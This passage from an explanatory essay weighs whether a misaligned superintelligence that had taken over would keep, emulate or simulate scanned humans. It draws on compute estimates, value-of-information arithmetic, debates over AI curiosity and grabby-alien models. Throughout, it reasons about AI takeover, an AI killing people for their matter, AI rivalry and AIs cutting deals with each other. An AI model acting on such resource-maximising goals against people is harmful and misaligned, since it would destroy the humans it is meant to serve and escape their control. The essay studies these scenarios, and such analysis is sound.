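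Developers might also influence the answer. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, suggests training AIs to be very risk averse. An agent is risk averse about resources if each additional unit is worth less to it than the last, so successful training would produce something like the second AI. The training wouldn't make the AI care about humans, though, and an AI that gives them zero weight would devote no resources to them under either formula.

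### The price of one second

A commenter on Greenblatt's post estimated how much computing an AI would give up by letting one biological human live. The commenter assumed that future hardware could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of matter, and that a minimally comfortable life ties up 100 times a person's weight in matter, or 8,000 kilograms for someone who weighs 80. Hardware made from that matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations every second, which the commenter compared to three billion years of work by all the computers that existed at the time. The commenter concluded that a misaligned AI would not keep humans in biological form.

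Emulating one second of a human life takes perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10²² operations. On the commenter's assumptions, the matter that keeps one body alive could run about 10¹⁷ people at the higher figure, more than ten million times the world's population. An AI that wanted humans around would get far more of them by running emulations than by keeping bodies alive.

The commenter doesn't derive the figure of 10³⁵, which the result depends on, but the laws of physics seem to allow it. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, describes the physicist Seth Lloyd's limit on computing speed, which is proportional to a computer's energy, including the energy of its mass. For one kilogram, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. But nobody knows how to build a machine that comes close to either number. Heat is a problem, as it is for a planet-sized computer, so hardware that dense would have to erase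 almost no information.

The comparison changes with today's chips, which perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ for eight tonnes. An emulation that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second would still take 16,000 times less mass than a living person requires, but one that needs 10²² would take about 600 times more. An AI soon after takeover might therefore need less mass to keep a few people alive than to run their scans, and this would reverse only as its hardware improved.

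A linear AI with a better use for its compute won't emulate humans, however little compute that takes. It will refuse to use 10²² operations for the same reason that it refuses to use 10³⁹. The lower requirement matters to an AI that gives humans a share of its resources, because the same share then supports far more human life.

### Impatience, rivalry and neglect

Greenblatt lists three reasons an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die, and thinks there is roughly a 20% chance that these reasons would matter. They apply somewhat differently to people the AI has already scanned.

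Impatience is one reason an AI might decline. If it cares much more about the near future than the distant future, a month's delay could lose it more than a millionth of everything it hopes to get, so it wouldn't pause to save anyone. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely, since an impatient AI gains less from winning and is more likely to accept a deal with humans. But impatience is mainly an obstacle to making the records of humans. An AI that already has them can wait until computing is plentiful and then compare running humans with whatever else it could do at the time, since steep discounting reduces the present value of both options equally.

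Rivalry between AIs could be a longer-lasting reason not to run humans. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that an AI with no interest in humans would destroy them for their resources and to stop them building a competitor. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that war between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A head start of a few days makes almost no difference to the total resources the AIs can eventually reach, but it could let one AI take a much larger share. An AI in that position must avoid even small distractions, such as running humans. Soares doubts that such fights would last long, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

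A rival makes additional computing valuable no matter how much an AI already has, so an AI with diminishing returns starts to behave like one with linear returns. It could keep the scans stored until the conflict ended, but the conflict might never end, or the AIs that cared about humans might lose. AI 2027 avoids the problem because its rival AIs make a deal.

The remaining obstacle is that an AI might neglect such a small task. Greenblatt says people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with their other work, because just getting organised takes too much effort. He thinks an AI might have the same problem, but considers it unlikely, since an AI carrying out a huge industrial expansion may be better placed to handle small tasks along the way.

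The commenter with the fruit example also argues that an AI that sometimes picks its less-preferred options is much less likely to complete a plan that requires many such choices. Suppose it chooses humans 1% of the time in a single decision. If preserving them takes ten separate decisions, each with the same 1% chance, the plan has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding. Real decisions wouldn't be independent in this way, because an AI can commit to a plan. But running stored humans does take many steps. The AI has to work out how neurons compute, build the emulations and give them surroundings. Much of that work is the same for one person as for billions, so the first run is the hardest to justify.

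### When any small preference could decide

Christiano also argued that Soares should put numbers on his claim. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even tiny preferences about humans, he wrote, would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks that minds tend to have messy preferences, and he knows of no convincing account on which an AI would reliably not care about humans at all.

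He acknowledges that his argument works in both directions. An AI might dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and a small preference of that kind would be just as decisive. At the time he thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Similarly, a slight interest in running stored humans could be enough to start a run, and a slight aversion could be enough to prevent one for good. For example, the AI might dislike the small risk that simulated people might interfere with its systems.

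Christiano also measures the resources humans would need as a fraction of the AI's total. People can spend $100 a year on almost anything without noticing, but an AI that values resources linearly would notice losing a trillionth of them, because it would consider what else it could do with them. His argument is strong for an AI that has diminishing returns or reserves a set share of resources for humans. It is weak for an AI that adds up the value of its goals and has at least one goal it can never fully satisfy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay that expects humanity to survive comfortably on meagre resources, also relies on AIs endorsing human welfare at least slightly.

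Even then, an AI that cares about humans might not care about the particular humans in the records. Soares told Christiano that he thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but that he expects it to build an optimised imitation. Similarly, people who preserve the natural environment might also change it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's supplement, that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for humans, so that it would want to edit the people it kept. One outcome they imagine, as an illustration rather than a prediction, is an AI that digitises everyone's brain and leaves the results in a simulated world.

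The AI could also be satisfied by a substitute that takes less computation. A commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet, and an AI might also accept a lookalike that copies human behaviour without reproducing a mind. The commenter suspects that many human desires don't work this way, since people often want the real thing. If the AI wanted real humans, a lookalike wouldn't satisfy it.

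Another commenter suggested that an AI with uploads might keep them paused until it had a reason to start them, since paused uploads use fewer resources. Greenblatt agreed that uploads that are never restarted count as dead, but wrote that running some of them would take so few resources that "literally any motive" would be enough. That is true of an AI that gives each of its motives a share of its computing. A linear AI would run uploads only if doing so were worth more to it than any other use of the same operations. A slight fondness for humans would rarely be enough, but information that the AI couldn't get with less computing might be.

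## Would a misaligned superintelligence be curious about humans?

*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a LessWrong post, separates instrumental curiosity, which is wanting to know something because the answer is useful, from terminal curiosity, which is wanting to know it with no use in mind. People mostly care about the truth because it helps them make predictions, but a child who loves dinosaurs has no practical purpose in learning about them.

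An AI's curiosity about humans could be instrumental, meaning it wants the information for some other goal, or terminal, meaning it values learning about them for its own sake. An AI with instrumental curiosity will simulate a human only when the result might change something it does. One with terminal curiosity might run a simulation just to see what happens, but only if it prefers that to whatever else it could learn with the same computing.

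### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists measure how useful an answer is by its value of information. Suppose an AI has to choose an action *a* without knowing which state *s* the world is in. It gives each state a probability P(*s*), and U(*a*, *s*) is how much it values the result of taking that action in that state. If it can first make an observation *e*, it can pick the best action for each thing it might see. The value of the observation is

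VOI = Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) U(*a*, *s*) − maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*) U(*a*, *s*).

The term before the minus sign is the result the AI can expect if it makes the observation and then chooses, and the term after is the result it can expect if it chooses now. The difference is zero when nothing the AI could observe would change its choice. Otherwise it is positive, and the AI should make the observation if the difference is greater than what the AI would lose by making it.

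For example, suppose some engineers died in the takeover and left behind a sealed vault whose contents are worth 100 units to the AI. It can blast through the wall, which gets all 100 units unless the vault has a trap that destroys the contents. Or it can dig slowly, which nets 80 units, after the extra effort, whether or not there is a trap. It thinks there is a 40% chance of a trap, so blasting is worth 60 units on average and the AI would dig.

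The AI also has scans of the engineers, so it could run one and ask. Suppose an engineer answers correctly 90% of the time. There is a 58% chance that the engineer reports no trap, in which case blasting is worth 93.1 units on average. There is a 42% chance that the engineer reports a trap, in which case the AI digs and gets 80. The expected result is 0.58 × 93.1 + 0.42 × 80 = 87.6 units, so the first interview is worth 7.6. The next few are worth less, even if the engineers' mistakes have nothing to do with one another:

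| Engineers asked | Expected result | Added by the last interview |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | |
| 1 | 87.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 89.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
| Certain knowledge | 92.0 | |

If each interview uses resources worth 1.5 units to the AI, and it has to decide in advance how many to hold, it should simulate only two engineers. Everyone else who ever worked on the vault could add at most 2.6 units between them. Simulating the same engineer again from the same scan and asking the same question would add nothing, because he would make the same mistake.

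The AI might not need to simulate anyone. If X-raying a vault's wall or finding its plans in an engineer's stored memories takes fewer resources than interviewing a simulated engineer, it will do that instead. A superintelligence would probably have few questions that only a running simulation of a human could answer. The more plausible ones concern things it can't observe directly, such as how alien civilisations behave. For nearly everything else, its instrumental curiosity about humans would run out quickly, so the case for long or numerous simulations depends more on terminal curiosity.

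### Musk's argument that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of making AI curious. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep humanity because humanity is interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

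Musk gave a fuller version in 2026 on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint. Dwarkesh Patel, a co-interviewer, asked why an AI would find humans the most interesting thing it could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that a curious AI would want variety as well as quantity. He said that killing everyone would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people might evolve. He added that these were only probabilities and that he wasn't sure an AI would stick to its mission.

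This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars because it only requires that an AI would learn more from the first human civilisation than from one more batch of identical robots. Humans don't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe. An AI whose interest in each subject falls as it learns more about it would reason this way, much like the AI with diminishing returns that splits its computing between theorems and humans.

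But the argument supports keeping records of people and using them to run simulations at least as well as it supports keeping people alive. If the AI has scanned everyone, it loses much less information by killing them. The scans don't show how humanity would develop, but a simulation could, and once the AI had better hardware, simulated people would need far less matter than living ones.

Musk repeated the claim in October 2026 on Walter Isaacson's podcast, *The Builders*. According to the Chinese translation in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he argued that a curious AI would support humanity to see what people eventually become. In the same interview, he compared people to chimpanzees in a forest and suggested that a far more intelligent AI would probably not care about us at all. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless developers succeed in giving the AI the curiosity he wants, and an AI with unintended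 goals might lack that curiosity.

In an interview released on 1 December 2026, Elon Musk gave a different reason for keeping people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports him arguing that humans are resilient and could serve as a safeguard if digital systems proved vulnerable. That would be an instrumental reason to keep biological humans, but a poor reason to simulate them, because a fault that brought down the AI's computers would probably stop the simulations too.

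### Familiarity with humans

A misaligned superintelligence might also be curious about humans without anyone designing it to be. Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text that humans wrote, and they have to learn a lot about people to do it well. A superintelligence developed from such a model would start with human concepts and a detailed picture of human life. If training also left it with a drive to do research, as Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine, people would be an obvious subject.

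This makes it more likely that an AI would think about humans, but it could know a lot about them without wanting to learn more. A tax accountant may know the tax code thoroughly and have no interest in reading it outside work. Familiarity could even reduce an AI's interest. If it already predicts people well, each additional person will surprise it less, and an AI that enjoys surprises would find more of them in subjects its training barely covered.

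### Why critics expect little curiosity, or the wrong kind

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement page about fascination that a superintelligence could test hypotheses and learn about the world without anything like fascination. They compare it to chess programs, which beat human players without the dedication and drive to win that those players need. A superintelligence might have its own messy collection of urges rather than being cold and logical, but they expect these urges to look very different from human ones.

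Chess programs show that a machine can be good at something without the emotion that makes humans good at it, but training could still produce curiosity. Evolution presumably made people curious because exploring was useful, and people now explore things that have no use. An AI that learned by trial and error might similarly keep a taste for exploring after it no longer needed one. This is a plausible way for an AI to get terminal curiosity, but we can't infer from it what the AI would be curious about.

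Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even an AI that valued interesting things would have better options than humans. It could build other minds to study or interact with, and for almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible mind wouldn't be human. Musk's point about variety partly answers this, since the AI might study humans as well as the minds it builds. But if human minds are only one of a trillion kinds it could build, they might get very little attention or none. Humans' main advantage is that they actually existed, which matters only to an AI that cares about real history.

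Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) objects that an AI's curiosity about humans might not be good for them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit ..." A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. After a thousand years of studying happy humans, it might prefer to study intelligent lizards. Fortune raised a similar worry, recalling a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills nearly everyone and keeps five people alive to torture.

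Alexander also doubts that anyone could produce the kind of curiosity Musk wants, because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. An AI might explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune, and pass every test of curiosity, because it has learned to seek certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. That would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might care only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children. If it measures interest by mathematical complexity, it would find random noise more interesting than humans.

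These examples are all invented, and Alexander calls the one about noise exaggerated. But his general point is strong because it applies even to an AI whose makers were trying to make it curious about people. In a misaligned AI, curiosity about humans in particular would have to arise by accident.

### How engineers make a program explore

A similar problem with noise has already occurred in much simpler systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and it can get stuck when rewards are rare because it can't tell whether it is getting closer to one. Engineers sometimes add a curiosity bonus, a reward for reaching situations the program hasn't seen before.

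Deepak Pathak and colleagues at UC Berkeley published an influential version in 2017, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their program worked in a loop:

- It converted the current screen of a video game into a short numerical description, keeping mainly what was relevant to its own actions.
- It predicted what the description would be after its next action.
- It took the action and compared the new screen with its prediction.
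- It received a reward that grew with the size of the error.

The total reward at each step was the game's own reward plus the program's prediction error multiplied by a constant that engineers choose. The program was therefore rewarded for going wherever it predicted badly, and as its predictions there improved, this extra reward shrank and it moved on. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it got through more than 30% of the first level without any reward from the game.

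In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tried another kind of bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where players must complete long sequences of actions before scoring. They rewarded the program for reaching screens on which one neural network poorly predicted the output of a second, fixed network, because the errors were larger on unfamiliar screens. The program scored about 8,150 points on average, compared with about 2,500 for the same learning method without the bonus and about 4,750 for an average human player.

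Another 2018 study, by several of the same researchers, placed a television in a virtual maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel at random. The program could never predict the next picture, so it kept getting the bonus from the television and took much longer to learn to reach the goal. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem. It is a small real example of Alexander's worry that a formal measure of curiosity might favour something people would find very boring.

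These experiments also weaken the argument from chess. Exploration for its own sake helps some programs learn, so engineers have a practical reason to build it in. But Pathak's method gives a bonus for prediction errors, so an AI with that kind of curiosity would lose interest in human minds as it got better at predicting them.

### What current models seem to like

Researchers have begun to measure what language models choose when nobody gives them a definite task. In an experiment reported in the 2025 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4, its developer, Anthropic, connected two copies of the model and let them talk with very little instruction. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to philosophical discussion of consciousness or their own existence, and many went on to spiritual themes and expressions of gratitude. In automated safety tests where the model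 had a specific task or role, it drifted into the same pattern within 50 turns in about 13% of cases.

The tendency is consistent, but the copies mostly discussed minds like their own and showed no special interest in humans. It might also not be an interest in the ordinary sense. If the model leans slightly towards a theme and each copy agrees enthusiastically with the other, the lean could grow until the conversation contains little else.

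In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung asked Claude models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose what to engage with, sometimes with costs or rewards attached. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably, more so in some models than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning.

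*Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (2025) tested curiosity in language models with behavioural tests and an adapted version of a psychological questionnaire designed for humans. The questionnaire separates the desire for information from thrill seeking and interest in other people. The models showed a stronger thirst for knowledge than humans but made more cautious choices when outcomes were uncertain. The questionnaire results are weak evidence of a drive to learn, since a model can learn from human text how a curious person answers.

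*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), by Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson, measured exploration through behavior rather than self-reports. It compared language models with 29,493 human players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to discover hundreds of others. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered far more.

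The study distinguished two motives in the players' choices. Uncertainty led players to try elements they had rarely used, and empowerment led them to choose elements likely to allow many further combinations. This is roughly the difference between seeking novelty and seeking information because it is useful. People used both, while most of the language models relied mainly on uncertainty. The game rewards discovery, though, so a player who does well may be good at the game without being curious.

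These studies tested models that are already out of date, and a superintelligence would differ from them in more important ways than age. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable and to seem interested in the person they are talking to, so a model's apparent interest in people may partly result from that training. None of the experiments asked a model to give up something it wanted in order to study humans. They also could not show which tendencies would survive further training, or which the AI would keep once it could change its own goals. The studies support the general idea of accidental drives, since they show that training can leave models with consistent leanings that nobody specifically asked for, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would have a drive to watch humans.

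### What a curious AI would do with the records

An AI that was curious about humans might begin by reading the scans. These would show what people were like when they died, including what they remembered, if the AI could decode the memories. The AI would need to run people only to learn what they would do next. In information theory, running a program adds no information if you already have the program and all its inputs, because they determine the output. But the output still has to be computed, and for something as complicated as a brain there may be no shortcut to running it.

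A small sample would answer most general questions of that kind. If the AI wants to know what fraction of people would accept a certain offer, it can simulate 10,000 people chosen at random, and the answer will usually be within one percentage point of the truth. Getting within a tenth of a point would take a million people, and simulating all 8.2 billion would only narrow the margin to about a thousandth of a point. Each person might need only a few simulated minutes. An AI with many different questions would need many such runs, but it could reuse the same people by resetting them to their original state.

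Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the physical ones as inconvenient, and use the scans to run many low-fidelity simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. It would learn general principles from these, simulate a trillion entities that resemble intelligent life, and then lose interest and move on to something else. He compares the low-fidelity humans to the citizens in SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. Most of the simulations he describes would therefore contain only lookalikes, and real human minds would appear only where a cruder model wasn't enough to answer a question.

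Musk's version of curiosity is the main one that would require simulating many people for a long time. An AI that wanted to see how humanity develops would have to simulate whole societies over generations, because a small sample of strangers can't show what a civilisation would become. The AI would easily have enough computing power for this. Running 8.2 billion people for a thousand simulated years at 10²² FLOP/s each takes about 2.6 × 10⁴² operations. Today's chips, powered by the Sun's full output, could do that in about 43 minutes, or in three days with 1% of that output.

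A superintelligence that simulated people out of curiosity would have to stay interested in them, though. Musk thinks we may be living in a simulation, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes him telling Isaacson that if so, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated". He concludes that humanity shouldn't be boring. By his reasoning, curiosity would keep simulated people running only while they had something new to show.

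## Would it simulate evolved species to predict alien civilisations?

An AI with no interest in life might still need to know what other intelligent life is like. If it spreads through space, it may eventually meet aliens, or AIs that aliens have built, which could compete with it for galaxies or trade with it. It would have to decide what share of its resources to put into defence, and what to offer in trade, long before it could observe any of them, so information about them could be very valuable to it.

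Humans are the only evolved species the AI knows of that can build an AI, so studying them would give it evidence about how such species arise and what kinds of AI they make. *Our Reality*, an online essay, argues that a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people, would therefore simulate a vast number of histories, from early life up to the creation of a superintelligence, to learn what rivals it might face. The essay concludes that our own world is probably one of these simulations. That conclusion also depends on contested assumptions about how to count observers, which aren't needed to explain why the AI would run the simulations.

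### When it would meet anyone

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when expanding civilisations would meet. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

Their model starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Life on Earth probably had to get through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. The model predicts that over 99%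 of advanced life will appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and after that nobody can evolve under an empty sky, so anyone who does see an empty sky must have arrived early. They estimate the model's three quantities from a few observations:

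- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced on planets that succeed. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests around 12 steps, and Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests around 4. They use 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date, on the assumption that humans have arrived at a typical time for a species that might become grabby.
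- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow-moving civilisations would show up as patches much larger than the full moon. Fast ones are hard to see, because anyone close enough to see them would usually already be inside their territory. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The middle half of the estimates is 0.49 to 2.2 billion years with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, and 0.19 to 0.88 billion years with twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light.

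Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, a sphere containing that many would have a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years, so neighbouring civilisations would originate very roughly 450 million to 3 billion light years apart.

The AI would see a neighbouring civilisation before meeting it, because light travels faster than any frontier, but it might not get much warning. Suppose two civilisations start at the same time and expand at half the speed of light. By the model's formulas, neither can see the other until two thirds of the time between their start and their meeting has passed. At three quarters of the speed of light, the figure is 86%. Predictions would be useful until the first sighting, and observation could gradually replace them afterwards.

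### How far to trust the estimate

The argument from human earliness depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being able to support life. Many astronomers doubt that they can, since such planets may suffer from stellar flares or always keep the same side facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that small stars being less hospitable would not by itself explain why humans appeared so early. With six hard steps, humans would still be among the earliest 10.6% of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. But being in the earliest tenth is only mildly surprising, so anyone who accepts the 10-billion-year limit has little reason to believe in a universe full of aliens.

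The empty sky may also be weaker evidence than the model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilisations might expand without changing how their territory looks from far away, so not seeing a frontier doesn't show that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which grabby territory looks only subtly different. We could then no longer infer from the data how fast civilisations expand, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky. Quiet neighbours would make prediction more useful to an AI planning its expansion, since it might get no warning of them.

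An AI might also calculate that it will never meet a rival, because intelligent life is too rare and the universe is expanding too fast. *Our Reality* lists this as a reason its own thesis could be false. Even a modest chance of a meeting could matter to a patient AI, given what it might lose. An AI that cares little about events 500 million years away would have no such motive, and even a patient one could store the scans for millions of years before starting the research.

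### From Earth's record to a range of alien values

In Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, the idea is called a "Fermi simulation", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no aliens. Any advanced civilisation would want an answer, they argue, and could simulate many possible civilisations to estimate how they are distributed across the universe. Nobody has worked out the method in detail, but it would go roughly like this:

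1. The AI builds models of evolution and society and adjusts them until they reproduce what happened on Earth, using fossils, genomes and human history.
2. It varies the conditions, such as the size of the star, the amount of ocean, the timing of mass extinctions and the kind of animal that first learns to use tools.
3. It runs the models many times and keeps the histories in which some species develops advanced technology.
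4. It studies what AI each species builds, including whether the makers intended its goals, and how that AI treats rivals.
5. It counts how often each kind of AI appears, and gives more weight to the kinds it is more likely to meet.

The weighting matters because the AI would not meet a random sample of civilisations. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, the civilisations that start earliest tend to end up with the most territory, so *Our Reality* suggests that an AI would simulate more histories in which technology appears early. The AI would also never meet a species that stayed at home, so it would want to know what expanding civilisations are like rather than civilisations in general.

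Fitting the models to Earth is difficult because Earth is a biased sample. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains that every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An event that happened only once, in the line that led to humans, is therefore weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. An AI built by humans has the same problem, since it couldn't have come from a planet where intelligence failed to evolve.

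Features that evolved more than once are better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, yet octopuses separately evolved memory, tool use and visual communication. Crows and elephants are also clever, although their lines split from ours long ago. This suggests that evolving a crow's intelligence from a simple nervous system isn't extremely hard. But no other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, so that further step could still be extremely hard.

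### The 2012 exchange about gold atoms

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion about whether AIs would need humans, one commenter claimed that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run historical simulations to understand the aliens they might encounter. The commenter included even "gold atom maximisers, with no shred of human values", though not every superintelligence, or even 99% of the likely ones.

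Someone objected that a single human generation would surely provide enough data. The commenter estimated that the research would go on for billions of years, because aliens could threaten the AI's life and humans are a source of clues about them that would be hard to exhaust.

Another participant accepted the motive but thought the simulations would use only a tiny portion of an interstellar civilisation's resources. Each additional unit of resources an AI used to model aliens would yield fewer insights, and even fewer that it could act on. The participant also warned that the motive wouldn't ensure that the simulated lives were good or long.

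These positions are compatible. A research programme can last for billions of years and still use a tiny share of the AI's computing. But the AI wouldn't necessarily study humans in all that time. A further participant raised the problem of opportunity cost, which applies even if humans are an inexhaustible source of evidence, and suggested several alternatives:

- studying AIs and their history, which would take fewer resources because the AIs exist anyway;
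- designing new life forms, which would allow experiments;
- studying existing non-human life;
- simulating or raising a few humans in many different scenarios, instead of re-creating the whole of human history.

The defender of the idea replied that history is valuable and can't be replaced once lost, and that non-human life leaves out the most interesting part of the AI's own origin. This is a good reason to keep the records but a weaker reason to run simulations from them. The defender admitted they were not overwhelmingly confident.

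Studying AIs is the strongest of these alternatives, since the rivals are likely to be AIs. A superintelligence could train thousands of small AIs under different conditions and see what goals they end up with. But it would still need to know which conditions alien makers tend to create, such as whether they race each other or take their time, and human experts can only guess. Nate Soares once estimated that a third of technologically advanced aliens accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, but called the number a wild guess. *Our Reality* argues for starting with the makers, because there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than of possible superintelligence.

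The AI might also find other life as it expands. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, planets where life has completed only one or two should be far more common than planets where it has completed all six. An AI that controls millions of galaxies might find many independent examples of simple life, and perhaps some of complex life. Humans are therefore likely to be most valuable as evidence early on, before the AI has other life to compare with Earth's.

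### A thousand histories or a million

An example shows why the returns diminish. Suppose the AI wants to know what share of evolved species build an AI that would attack a neighbour on contact. Its model, run an unlimited number of times, would give 30%. With *N* runs, the estimate will typically miss that figure by about

√(0.3 × 0.7 / *N*).

If the true figure is 30%, an estimate from a thousand simulated histories has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so 95% of the time it will be within 2.8 points of 30%. With a million histories, it will be within 0.09 points 95% of the time. The AI does a thousand times as much computing to make its estimate about 32 times more precise.

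But the model may be wrong. Suppose the true share among real aliens is 35%, because the model assumes that tool-using species descend from animals that lived in groups, as human ancestors did, and this is often false elsewhere. Every run repeats the same mistake, so the five-point error stays however many runs there are. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives the typical total error:

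| Simulated histories | Typical sampling error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

Simulating a million histories instead of a thousand improves the answer by only 0.2 points. The AI could try different assumptions to see how much the result changes, but it would need new evidence, such as life from another planet, to tell which of the resulting answers was right.

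An experiment with today's language models has the same limitation. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) describes simulations in which language-model agents play alien civilisations with different worldviews. Militaristic civilisations behaved aggressively towards weaker ones, which the paper relates to Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing our location to advanced aliens. But militarism was an input, so running the simulation more often couldn't show how many real civilisations are militaristic.

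Rare dangers are the best reason to run more histories. If one species in 10,000 builds an especially destructive kind of AI, a thousand runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million would produce about a hundred examples. But an AI that expected to have a dozen neighbours would have only about a 0.1% chance of meeting that kind of AI. The extra runs would be worthwhile only if the danger were extreme and the AI could prepare for it.

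Even so, a small number of histories could include an enormous number of people. A thousand histories, each with Bostrom's 100 billion people living for 50 years, would contain 100 trillion people. Simulating them at 10²² operations per second for each brain would take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ operations. Today's chips, powered by the whole output of the Sun, would need about 17 days. An interstellar AI could therefore simulate a great many humans with a tiny share of its resources.

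### Re-running evolution

These figures assume that the AI starts with humans. Simulating their evolution as well would take far more computation. Insects have most of the nervous systems on land. There are about 10¹⁹ of them, and giving each one a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons makes 10²⁴ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for other animals, then roughly estimate the computing power needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year.

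They put the answer between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Their factors multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end, a thousand times the printed figure. The next table uses the multiplied figures and the most computing power the Sun could support, about 1.3 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | One history at the Sun's ceiling | A thousand histories |
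|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons lumped together | 1 | 10³⁴ | 0.02 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 24 seconds | 7 hours |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Many compartments per neuron | 12 billion | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 9 years | 9,000 years |

The last two columns assume hardware near the thermodynamic limit. At the efficiency of today's chips, the times in them would be about 13,000 times longer. An AI with only one star might need a substantial share of its resources for a thousand detailed re-runs, while one with millions of galaxies would need only a tiny share.

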